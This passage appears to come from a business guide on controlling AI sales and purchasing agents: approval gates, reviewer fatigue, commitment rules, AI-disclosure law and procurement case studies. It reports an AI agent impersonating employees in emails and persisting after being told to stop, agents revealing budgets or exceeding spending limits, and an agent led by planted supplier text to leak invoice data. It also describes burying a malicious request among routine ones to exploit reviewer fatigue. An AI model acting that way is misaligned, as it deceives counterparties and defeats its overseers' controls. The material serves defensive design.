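chance of harm × loss × detection rate > cost of review.

Suppose one order in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful order costs the firm $20,000, and each review takes about five minutes of a buyer's time, which costs $4. Without review, the firm loses an average of $20 per order. A buyer who catches 90% of harmful orders saves $18 of that, more than the $4 the review costs. A buyer who catches only 13.6% saves $2.72, so the firm loses an average of $1.28 on every review and may also believe it is protected. Review breaks even when the buyer catches 20% of harmful orders.

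If a bad order costs only $500, the average loss is 50 cents, and even a perfect reviewer can't justify the gate.

The cost of review should include the good orders that the reviewer turns down. If a buyer wrongly refuses 14% of harmless orders and each refusal costs $30 in delay, that adds about $4 per order and doubles the cost of the gate. The firm should also count only the harm that would get through without the gate. If an automated reviewer has already stopped 83% of harmful orders, a buyer who catches 90% of the remainder saves $3.06 per order, which is less than the cost of the wrong refusals alone. The gate would be worth its full cost again if a bad order cost more than about $26,000. Averages also understate the danger of a loss that could bankrupt the firm, so a gate on an action that risks such a loss may be worth having even if it costs more than it saves on average.

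How reliably a person catches dangerous actions at one approval gate depends partly on how many other requests they review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review.

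An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious request among routine ones. In the simulation, if the system sent most routine actions for approval, 50 of them were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If it sent only about a quarter, the attack didn't work until there were around 100 routine actions.

These results follow from the fatigue Turan assumed, so they don't show where a real buyer's limit lies, though the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests there is one. Adding a gate for a minor action is therefore likely to make the same approver a little less reliable on major ones.

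### One decision for a whole deal

A firm can cut the number of approval requests by having the agent ask once for the whole deal. For the furniture maker's carton order, the agent might ask separately for permission to open last year's file, contact three suppliers, press one for a discount and place the order. By the fourth request, the buyer has probably stopped reading. It's better to let the agent do the early steps within its permissions, then ask the buyer just before the purchase order to approve the supplier, quantity, price, delivery date and terms together.

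Long tasks may also need an earlier check, because the agent can waste hours on a wrong assumption. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model that schedules checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the work that followed it. They tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised agents and fixed their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The study was about saving time rather than preventing harm, but it supports asking the buyer to confirm the specification and the shortlist before the agent spends a day negotiating.

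For an early check like this, IMDA suggests letting the person edit the plan. A buyer can then add a supplier or correct the specification, which is quicker than rejecting the plan and waiting for another.

Approving a plan can't replace approving the final action, because the agent may depart from the plan later. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the outside auditor only summary totals. Partway through, text planted in a supplier's note leads it to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

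### What an approval request should show

To find out what would help that approver, Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. The requests came from email and calendar work, shared documents and procurement. Each volunteer used one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
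| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. The further improvement from organising the full log was smaller and could be chance, since only 20 people used each design. The volunteers were also expecting trouble more than a buyer who sees one bad order in 1,000 would.

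Subject to that warning, the gate test gives a rough estimate of what a better request saves. On an order with an average expected loss of $20, raising detection from 45% to about 76% saves about another $6. The better request took 17 seconds longer to read.

The best design quoted the user's original restriction word for word, gave the exact action, stated its combined effect in one sentence and linked that sentence to the supporting records. For the carton order, such a request might read:

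- You asked for: "2,000 cartons to last year's specification, cheapest supplier that can deliver by the 20th."
- Action: send a purchase order to Northgate Packaging for 2,000 cartons at $1.20 each, for delivery on the 18th.
- Who is bound: the firm will owe $2,400 and can cancel only if Northgate agrees.
- What changes: last year's cartons had double walls, and these have single walls.
- Records: last year's order and the three original quotes.

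The fourth line is the most likely to stop a bad order. A request that read "Approve purchase order 4471 to Northgate, $2,400?" would have hidden the problem.

The facts in an approval request should come from the firm's own systems wherever possible. An agent that has misread the specification will repeat the mistake in its summary, and a hijacked agent may write a misleading one. Tencent's coding agent, a case study in IMDA's framework, explains complicated commands in plain language, for example by adding that a database backup won't change the original. This helps an approver who can't read the command, but the command should stay visible because the explanation may be wrong.

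IMDA advises keeping requests short and stating the risk clearly, since long logs are hard to decipher. The experiment's results broadly support this, although its shortest request performed worst. A good request leaves out material that doesn't bear on the decision and keeps the restriction, the effect and the exceptions. Very long chains of steps remain hard to summarise. When the harm depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests, whether they saw the full log or the organised version.

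Software can do some of this work for the approver. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which records went into each file and compares the result with the user's restrictions. When the monitor could block actions, one test agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attack runs, compared with 52 without it. The agent also completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. The monitor needs complete records of what the agent did, and it blocked far more legitimate work when some were missing.

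Approval should apply only to the exact action the approver was shown. If the price or recipient changes afterwards, the agent has to ask again. If the approver doesn't answer, the agent shouldn't place the order, even if the supplier's price is about to expire. IMDA likewise recommends refusing the action by default when the responsible person is unreachable.

### Choosing and testing the approver

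The approver has to know enough to spot a bad request. IMDA gives the example of people who build software by describing it to an agent but lack the engineering skill to judge the code. Likewise, someone in accounts can check that an order fits the budget but may not know that single-walled cartons will collapse under the weight of a table top.

Reviewers can work hard and still miss a fault if their checks can't reveal it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The reviewers ran tests and looked at outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence barely varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A firm should therefore decide beforehand what evidence each kind of request needs. For a carton order, that might be the old and new specifications side by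 side.

The approver also needs time and the standing to refuse. At five minutes each, 20 requests take an hour and 40 minutes, and a manager who adds them to someone's full workload is in effect asking for quick approvals. A junior buyer will hesitate to block an order that the head of purchasing wants. It helps if approvers don't report to the person who set the task, and if refusals don't count against them. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason before the person approves or rejects. If a firm asks for reasons only when someone refuses, it makes approving easier than refusing.

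IMDA recommends checking whether approvers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean they are rubber-stamping requests or that the agent is performing well. Fast responses are also ambiguous when most requests are simple.

A firm can test whether approvers catch errors by inserting requests with a known fault, such as a changed specification or a delivery date after the deadline, and recording the result. The software must ensure that approving a test request has no effect, as the vendor did in Anthropic's study. The faults should resemble real ones, and some should come late in a busy day, when attention is likely to be lowest. Approvers should be told that tests occur, but not when. Telling them is fairer, and expecting an occasional fault may keep them alert.

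A fairly small number of tests can be enough to judge a gate. If a buyer catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate is probably between 70% and 97%, far above the 20% needed in the $20,000 example. If the buyer catches only three, the rate is probably between 5% and 36%, and the gate may be costing more than it saves. In that case, the firm should send that buyer fewer requests, improve the information in them and test again. If the result is still poor, it should lower the agent's spending limit or have a person place those orders.

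## Rules for what an agent may say and promise

Human approval works well for occasional large decisions, but agents also send many routine messages that nobody reads first, and one careless sentence can commit the firm. Banning all commitments doesn't help much, because a sales agent that can't state a price is of little use. The firm has to decide which statements the agent may make and enforce those limits in software as much as possible.

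### Five kinds of statement

The table below sorts statements by what a reader could hold the firm to. The examples come from a firm that sells temperature sensors to food distributors.

| Kind | Example | Rule | Who may release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact from an approved source | "The battery lasts two years." | It must match a current record | The agent |
| Opinion or comparison | "It's more reliable than the rival model." | Approved wording only, with evidence for any comparison | The agent, once a marketing manager has approved the wording |
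| Non-binding proposal | "We could discuss a trial of 50 sensors." | It must say what is undecided and who decides | The agent, on listed subjects |
| Binding offer | "500 sensors at $38 each." | It must go through the quote tool | The agent up to its limit, a manager above it |
| Admission or waiver | "The fault was ours." | The agent never writes one | A named person in legal or finance |

A message often contains several kinds of statement, so the rules apply to each sentence separately. If a sentence could fit two kinds, the stricter rule applies.

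An approved source is a record that somebody keeps current, such as the product database. Old emails and the agent's memory don't count. If the answer to a buyer's question isn't in the record, the agent should say it doesn't know and pass the question on.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales of goods that nearly every US state has adopted, general praise creates no warranty, but a specific statement about the goods can. Even a recommendation can create one if the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the product for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. For example, if a distributor describes its freezers and asks which sensor to buy, an agent that replies "This one would suit you" may create a warranty. It is safer for the agent to give the sensor's temperature range and let an engineer make the recommendation.

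A proposal stays non-binding only if the whole message reads that way. If an email opens with "subject to contract" but ends with "just reply yes to confirm", the buyer may reasonably believe that replying yes makes the deal binding.

Price offers normally need a person's approval, but a tool that enforces a discount limit can replace that approval for small discounts. A purchasing agent needs the same rule for accepting a supplier's price as for making an offer, because a contract is created whether the agent accepts the supplier's price or the supplier accepts the agent's offer.

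An agent can easily admit fault or waive a right by accident. A purchasing agent that tells a late supplier "no problem" may weaken the firm's claim for the delay. A coding agent that answers a bug report with "our update deleted your data" has admitted a fault that nobody has investigated. *Delegating to Machines* (IAPP, 2026), a presentation by practising lawyers for an association of privacy professionals, asks whether some acts should always require a human, including forming contracts, waiving legal rights and accepting arbitration clauses. An agent can still acknowledge a complaint and name the person who will deal with it.

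### Enforcing the rules outside the prompt

Even a clear prompt and an automatic filter leave some errors. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared two AI sales agents on 100 live websites. One was Javo, which Tannenbaum's own company sells, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The prompt for both listed the allowed offers and forbade any others, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements against the site's data before the visitor saw them. Human auditors still found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. They also found three unauthorised offers from the GPT-5.2 agent. If an agent writes three messages per conversation, a rate of 0.56% means an unsupported claim in about one conversation in sixty.

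Javo's training included examples of following a site's policies. A version trained without these examples scored slightly higher on a sales test (7.13 against 7.01 out of 10) but scored 58% instead of 73% on a test of handling shop tasks within policy. A firm that chooses an agent by its sales results alone may therefore choose one that promises too much.

Four controls catch different errors, and each has gaps.

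Prices should come from the pricing system. The agent writes a placeholder for the product and quantity, and software inserts the current price just before the message is sent. This stops the agent from inventing a figure, but it can still choose the wrong product or describe a price in words, such as "about half what you pay now". The inserted price can also be out of date. The agents in Tannenbaum's trial used site data that refreshed every 24 hours, so a price that changed at noon could stay wrong until the next day. Even a correct price can mislead if it is incomplete. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says that prices in agents' marketing campaigns must include all unavoidable charges.

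Binding offers should leave the firm only through a quote tool. The agent enters the customer, product, quantity and discount. The tool rejects any discount above the agent's limit, then adds a quote number, an expiry date and the firm's conditions. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant that promises in a signed document to hold an offer open until a certain date can't withdraw it before then, up to a limit of three months. Wording the expiry date as "Lapses on 14 May unless we withdraw it sooner" avoids making that promise. The tool can't check the email sent with the quote, where the agent might write "don't worry about the expiry date" or add free installation worth more than the discount limit.

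The firm should also prevent the agent from accepting terms by click or signature. The agent gets no electronic-signature tool, its ordering connection can't be used to accept new terms, and a person accepts each supplier's terms before the agent starts. IAPP's presenters say an AI's click on "I agree" isn't automatically invalid but call it "a litigation magnet". These controls don't stop an agent from writing "those terms are fine" in an email, and they don't help if a supplier's terms take effect through conduct, such as keeping the goods.

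The last control is to check every outgoing message against a list of approved claims. Simple software can hold any message that contains a percentage, a date or a word such as "guarantee". A second model can then compare each claim with the list and pass the message or send it to a person. The categories in Tannenbaum's audit are a useful starting point. They include unsupported claims, unauthorised offers, false scarcity ("only 2 rooms left" when 14 are available), invented popularity, and further pressure after a clear refusal.

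A message check is weakest when the meaning depends on earlier messages. If a buyer writes "So you guarantee the 20th?" and the agent answers "Yes, that's right", the answer contains no date, price or suspicious word. The checker has to read the whole conversation, which exposes it to any text the buyer has planted there, so it should have no tools and be able only to pass or hold a message. It will still miss misleading omissions and any approved claim that is wrong.

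### A request for 12% and a guaranteed date

Suppose the firm, Halden Sensors, lets its agent grant discounts of up to 5% and its sales manager up to 15%. A buyer wants 500 sensors at a list price of $40 each, or $20,000 in total. She asks for 12% off and a guarantee that they will arrive by 3 June. A compliant reply might read:

> I'm an AI agent acting for Halden Sensors. I can offer 5% off 500 sensors, which comes to $19,000. The attached quote, Q-1182, sets out the terms and lapses on 14 May unless we withdraw it sooner. I can't approve the 12% discount you asked for, so I've sent your request to our sales manager, Daniel Reyes. We currently estimate delivery on 3 June, but only our head of operations, Maria Lind, can guarantee a date, and I've asked her to. Please don't rely on the 12% discount or a guaranteed delivery date until they confirm it in writing.

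A faulty reply could sound friendlier:

> Hi Priya, 12% shouldn't be a problem. I just need Daniel to sign it off. We'll make sure the sensors reach you by 3 June, so you can go ahead and book your installers.

The faulty reply probably doesn't create a contract at 12%, since it mentions a further approval. But it makes that approval sound like a formality, so a later refusal will look like a broken promise. The delivery sentence is more dangerous because "We'll make sure" turns an estimate into a guarantee, and the agent then invites the buyer to spend money based on it. If the sensors arrive late, she can cite the installers' bill as a loss. The reply also doesn't say that an AI wrote it.

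A crude filter might pass the faulty reply because the 12% figure came from the buyer, the 3 June date matches the delivery system, and the word "guarantee" doesn't appear.

The manager's 15% limit covers the discount but not the delivery guarantee, which also costs money. Suppose the guarantee refunds 20% of the price if the sensors are late, and one order in five is late. On a price of $17,600, it would cost $704 on average. With the $2,400 discount, the total is 15.5% of the list price, more than the manager may give away. If he and the head of operations still want the deal, somebody more senior has to approve it. The tool should then issue a new quote and withdraw Q-1182, so only one offer is open.

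### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that this includes a firm that builds a chatbot for its own use. A firm that connects a rented model to its own tools and gives the result its own name is therefore probably a provider.

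A firm that uses a vendor's finished agent is usually only a deployer, and the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act falls on the vendor. The firm should still check that the disclosure works and leave it switched on. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

Under the guidelines, an agent that negotiates, buys or handles correspondence should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it acts for, even if the person it writes to represents a company. The guidelines aren't binding, and Article 50(1) mentions only the disclosure that it is an AI, but a regulator will probably use the guidelines as a starting point.

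A label at the top of an email or a statement in a chatbot's opening sentence is enough to disclose that the agent is an AI, but a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The agent must also answer honestly when someone asks what it is. Messages between two agents are exempt if no person is meant to receive them.

No disclosure is necessary when a person has properly reviewed the AI's text and sends it as the main contact. Having the chance to review it isn't enough. If a manager approves a template and the agent then sends fifty emails and handles the replies, the firm should assume that the emails need a label.

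Article 50(2) separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, including text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That grace period did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm also warns that a correctly labelled statement can still be an unfair commercial practice if it misleads people.

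US state rules are narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. It applies when the aim is to deceive the person about the content of a message and encourage a sale, and a firm that clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. Maine passed a broader law for consumer trade in 2025. It requires a notice whenever a chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, whatever the firm intended. In ordinary consumer sales, Utah requires disclosure when the customer clearly asks. California's SB 942 covers large generators of images, video and audio, so it hardly affects an agent that writes emails. It took effect on the same day as Article 50, according to the news site Forkast. A firm that discloses in every first message doesn't have to work out which of these laws covers which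 buyer.

### How disclosure changes buyers' behaviour

Firms have worried about disclosing that a sales agent is a bot since Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment in 2019. Chatbots offering loan renewals sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones when customers didn't know they were talking to a bot. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, as Tannenbaum reports. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) calls the 2019 study the first large-scale experiment on AI sales.

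Newer results suggest that the penalty for disclosure has shrunk, at least on websites. On the 20 sites with staffed chat in Tannenbaum's trial, Javo introduced itself as an AI, and 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with it went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% for human staff. The vendor ran the study itself, without independent statistical review. The paper gives the margin for judging Javo no worse than people as 10% in its plan and 7% in its results, but the result passes under both. The trial shows that a disclosed AI can sell about as well as the sites' ordinary staff, but it can't measure the effect of disclosure because no visitors met an undisclosed version of Javo.

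Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of an AI label on its own, though on political topics. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a persuasive chatbot about a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one, a difference too small to matter. When people also saw the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

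Even without a label, at least 98% of participants recognised that they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. That may help explain the gap between the two periods, because people now expect a machine in a chat window on a shop's website, whereas customers in 2019 had less reason to. If this explanation is right, disclosure might still reduce sales where people expect a human, such as on a phone call or in a personal email.

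An AI label also does little to protect buyers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a large shopping experiment in which labels modelled on those of online shops did not seem to be enough to make people recognise AI-driven persuasion. A firm that wants buyers to judge its agent's advice fairly should have the agent say that it works for the seller and recommends only the seller's products.

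### Confidential information and borrowed names

Under least privilege, a sales agent shouldn't see other customers' prices or the plans for next year's sensor. If it serves two competing distributors, it should start each conversation with a separate memory, so that one buyer's plans can't appear in a reply to the other. The message check can also hold any email that names another customer or an unreleased product, but it will miss a paraphrase such as "another large distributor in your city pays less".

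The agent's instructions may also leak, so the firm shouldn't write any that it would be ashamed to see quoted. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the instructions told a campaign's chatbot to hide its persuasive goal. People who saw these instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

An agent should never sign as a named employee. If it writes as Daniel Reyes, the buyer will reasonably think the message comes from a manager who can grant a 15% discount. An invented name such as "Emma from Sales" doesn't borrow Daniel's authority, but it still suggests a human. In guidance quoted by Taylor Wessing (2026), the CMA tells firms to consider labelling an agent so that customers don't mistake it for a real person. A plain name such as "Halden sales agent (AI)" works, with Daniel listed as the contact. Daniel can sign a draft if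 he reads it, takes responsibility for it and sends it himself.

### Correcting a wrong statement

Suppose the agent tells thirty distributors that the sensors are accurate to within 0.1°C, when the correct figure is 0.5°C. The firm should first stop the agent from making the claim again, then search its sent messages for everyone who received it. A named person should write to each recipient in the same email thread, where the recipient will find the correction next to the error:

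> On 4 May our AI agent told you that our sensors are accurate to within 0.1°C. That was wrong. The correct figure is 0.5°C. If you have ordered sensors or changed any plans because of the earlier figure, please tell Maria Lind before you go further.

The correction repeats the false figure so the reader knows what to disregard. It includes a request for customers who relied on the figure to come forward, because they need individual answers. The legal team decides what the firm owes them, so the correction leaves that out. Many recipients would never notice the change if the firm sent a vague "updated specification" instead, though that would be less embarrassing.

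The agent can correct a wrong meeting time by itself, but a person should handle any error about price, safety, performance or delivery. The firm also has to fix the cause, because if the product database holds the wrong figure, the message check will approve the same error again. Lewis Silkin's summary of the CMA guidance says firms must act quickly when an agent's poor performance breaks consumer law, for example by refining its prompts or workflow.

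### A notice of limited authority

A notice in the agent's first message can tell outsiders what the agent may not do:

> This message comes from an AI agent acting for Halden Sensors. The agent can give product information and issue numbered quotes. It cannot promise any other price or discount, guarantee a delivery date, accept or change contract terms, or admit or waive a claim. Halden is bound only by a numbered quote that you accept before it lapses, or by a document signed by an authorised manager. To check what the agent has told you, contact Daniel Reyes.

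The notice makes it much harder for a buyer to argue that the agent had apparent authority to promise something on the list. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" offers much less protection, because the reader can't tell which statements to doubt. The notice also covers both disclosures in the Commission's guidelines.

The notice works only if the buyer sees it in time. If the buyer's own AI agent receives the message, the buyer may never see the notice, and courts haven't settled whether it is enough for the agent to have read it. A short confirmation from a person on the buyer's side removes that doubt.

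The notice also does not excuse false information. The agent has authority to describe the product, as the notice leads buyers to expect, and an accuracy figure is part of that description even if it is wrong. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says a firm is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses* adds that breaches of UK consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of global turnover. Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, expects some firm to argue that an AI notice made the customer partly responsible for checking. *Moffatt* weighs against that argument, and English law requires a contract term that excludes liability for misrepresentation to be reasonable.

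Halden can also undo the notice by repeatedly honouring discounts that its agent promised without a numbered quote.

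## Agents that source and buy

A purchasing agent needs the same rules on offers and admissions as a sales agent, and it also spends the firm's money. A purchase usually goes through seven steps between the first request and the final payment. The agent can do much of this work, but it shouldn't be able to complete a purchase by itself.

### From request to payment

For the furniture maker's 2,000 cartons, the firm might divide the work like this:

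| Step | What the agent may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Find suppliers | Search the approved list and suggest new names | Add a supplier to the list |
| Invite quotes | Send the standard request to approved suppliers and report it | Reveal the budget or a rival's quote |
| Negotiate | Exchange offers within written limits | Agree to anything outside them |
| Award | Rank the quotes and recommend one, with the originals attached | Choose the winner |
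| Order | Draft the order and send it once a buyer approves | Change it after approval |
| Match the invoice | Compare it with the order and the delivery record, and query differences | Edit either record |
| Pay | List the invoices that match | Release money or change bank details |

One approval can cover both the award and the order. The agent can place small reorders without approval if a buyer has already agreed to the price and the supplier allows cancellation.

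Adding a supplier to the approved list makes that company eligible for every later order, so a person should first confirm that the company exists and can do the work.

Matching an invoice means comparing it with the order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the supplier bills for 2,000 cartons at $1.20 each and the warehouse counted 1,900, the firm would overpay by $120 if it paid in full. Ordinary software can do this arithmetic. An agent is more useful when the invoice describes the goods differently from the order, or when someone has to write to the supplier about the missing cartons. It needs only read access to the records for this work. With write access, it might resolve the mismatch by changing the count to 2,000.

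When the order, delivery record and invoice match, the payment system can pay on the due date without an agent. It should send the money to the bank account on file and ignore any account number on the invoice.

### Separate roles for choosing, approving and paying

Firms have long had different employees choose the supplier, approve the order and make the payment, so that a dishonest buyer can't pay a friend's company without help. The same separation helps with AI agents, because a supplier can mislead them. Suppose a quote contains a hidden line claiming that the firm has already agreed to a $900 handling charge. A single agent that ranks quotes, approves orders and pays invoices may carry that claim through all three steps. If the payment system reads only the approved order and the warehouse's record, the hidden line never reaches it. The hijacked procurement agent in the Five Eyes agencies'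 scenario had no such separation.

Giving the three roles to three agents helps much less if the agents run on the same model and read the same text. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad orders, 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same orders.

Approval by a second agent can be a weak check on the first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices run by an agent called Claudius. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, another agent built on the same model, which was supposed to approve all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price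 of an item. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, worked out better. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Separate agents can therefore help by specialising, even when they add little as a check on one another. To provide that check, a person or a fixed rule should take at least one of the three roles. In most firms the simplest arrangement is for the agent to recommend, a buyer to approve and the payment system to pay.

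### What shopkeeping agents bought and gave away

In the shop's first months, in 2025, Claudius ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others made similar requests. Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, quoted prices without checking what the cubes had cost, and sold many at a loss. Anthropic also reports that customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

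In the second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius was running on newer models by then, but Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. The agent had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting, and the inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to ask a person before each purchase.

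These controls didn't cover every kind of bad deal. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and its manager were ready to go ahead when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The contract was worth only about $260, so a spending limit would have done little to prevent it. A rule that the agent may buy only for immediate delivery would have stopped it.

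Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tried to break the system. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, their Claudius started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 each. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that it lost more than $1,000 within three weeks and gave away nearly all its stock. The PlayStation 5 it bought costs several times the $80 limit, which suggests that somebody let the order through or that the limit wasn't properly enforced.

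The reporters were trying to cause trouble, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. A café in Stockholm is a better guide to ordinary buying. Since April 2026, Andon Labs has let an agent called Mona manage the café while people serve the customers. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at launch. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in the first weeks, partly on setup, while the café made $5,700 in sales. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

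Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects the agent forgot its earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the text the model could read. If so, changing the ordering tool can solve the problem, but a better prompt won't. Before each order, the tool can show the stock on hand, the orders already on the way and last month's use. It can also hold a second order to the same supplier on the same day.

Mona also signed emails to the alcohol-licensing authority with the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a person. Andon told it to stop, but it then used another employee's name. The firm can prevent this by having the mail system set the sender's name and signature.

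By November the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Andon doesn't run the café as a commercial venture, but a firm that needs a profit should subtract the agent's running costs from any savings it brings.

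### Walmart's negotiations with small suppliers

Walmart's use of negotiating software from Pactum is the best-known commercial case. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2022) describes a pilot in which a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers. Walmart had hoped to reach agreement with 20% of them and reached it with 64%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

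The first two results show that small suppliers will negotiate with software. The savings are harder to judge because the figures come from Walmart, and without a comparison group of similar suppliers, nobody can tell how much a human buyer would have saved. Longer payment terms also move a cost to the supplier, who has to finance the delay. If financing costs 8% a year, paying ten days later is worth about 0.2% of the invoice to Walmart.

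Later accounts describe growth more often than they measure savings. The packaging company Packative says Walmart has extended the system to more than 2,000 suppliers in several countries. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics research centre (CTL), reports that Walmart's AI now settles replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, the software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but a person still approves the final agreement. In Fortune (2021), Pactum's chief executive estimated the gain at 2.8% to 6.8% per deal, but Pactum sells the software, and its figure is well above what Walmart's pilot achieved.

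Small, repeated contracts suit the method mainly because nobody would otherwise negotiate them. On a $10,000 contract, a saving of 1.5% is $150. A buyer whose time costs $48 an hour would use that up in just over three hours. Software can run thousands of such negotiations at once. If 64% of 2,000 similar suppliers agreed, the savings would total $192,000, before the cost of the software.

These contracts also resemble one another, so the firm can list in advance which terms the agent may trade and soon compare hundreds of results. A bad deal costs little. A contract for a custom-built production line has none of these advantages. The terms are new, one mistake could be ruinous, and the supplier may know things the firm can learn only through conversation.

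Suppliers may also dislike negotiating with a machine. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on Walmart and Maersk's use of Pactum describes difficulty maintaining supplier relationships. A saving of 1.5% may not justify risking the relationship with a supplier that the firm would struggle to replace.

### Agents bargaining with agents

Pactum's software mostly deals with people, but suppliers can use agents too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each buyer's agent was told never to exceed its budget, but the models agreed to deals above budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, in cases where the agent should have walked away.

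Generous budgets caused a different problem, overpayment. The agents had instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked. Some sellers then demanded more than the list price, and the buyers' agents paid it. Even when they didn't pay above list price, agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. A firm that gives its agent a larger budget than it needs may therefore pay higher prices.

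Newer models seem to follow their limits better. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each with a simulated opponent. Seven never committed a serious breach, such as making an offer beyond their own price limit, and the worst did so in 2.06% of negotiations. Each model also faced 600 cases in which no acceptable deal existed, and the 13 models together made one bad deal. Even so, a 2% breach rate would produce about 40 breaches in 2,000 negotiations, so the purchasing system needs to enforce the limit.

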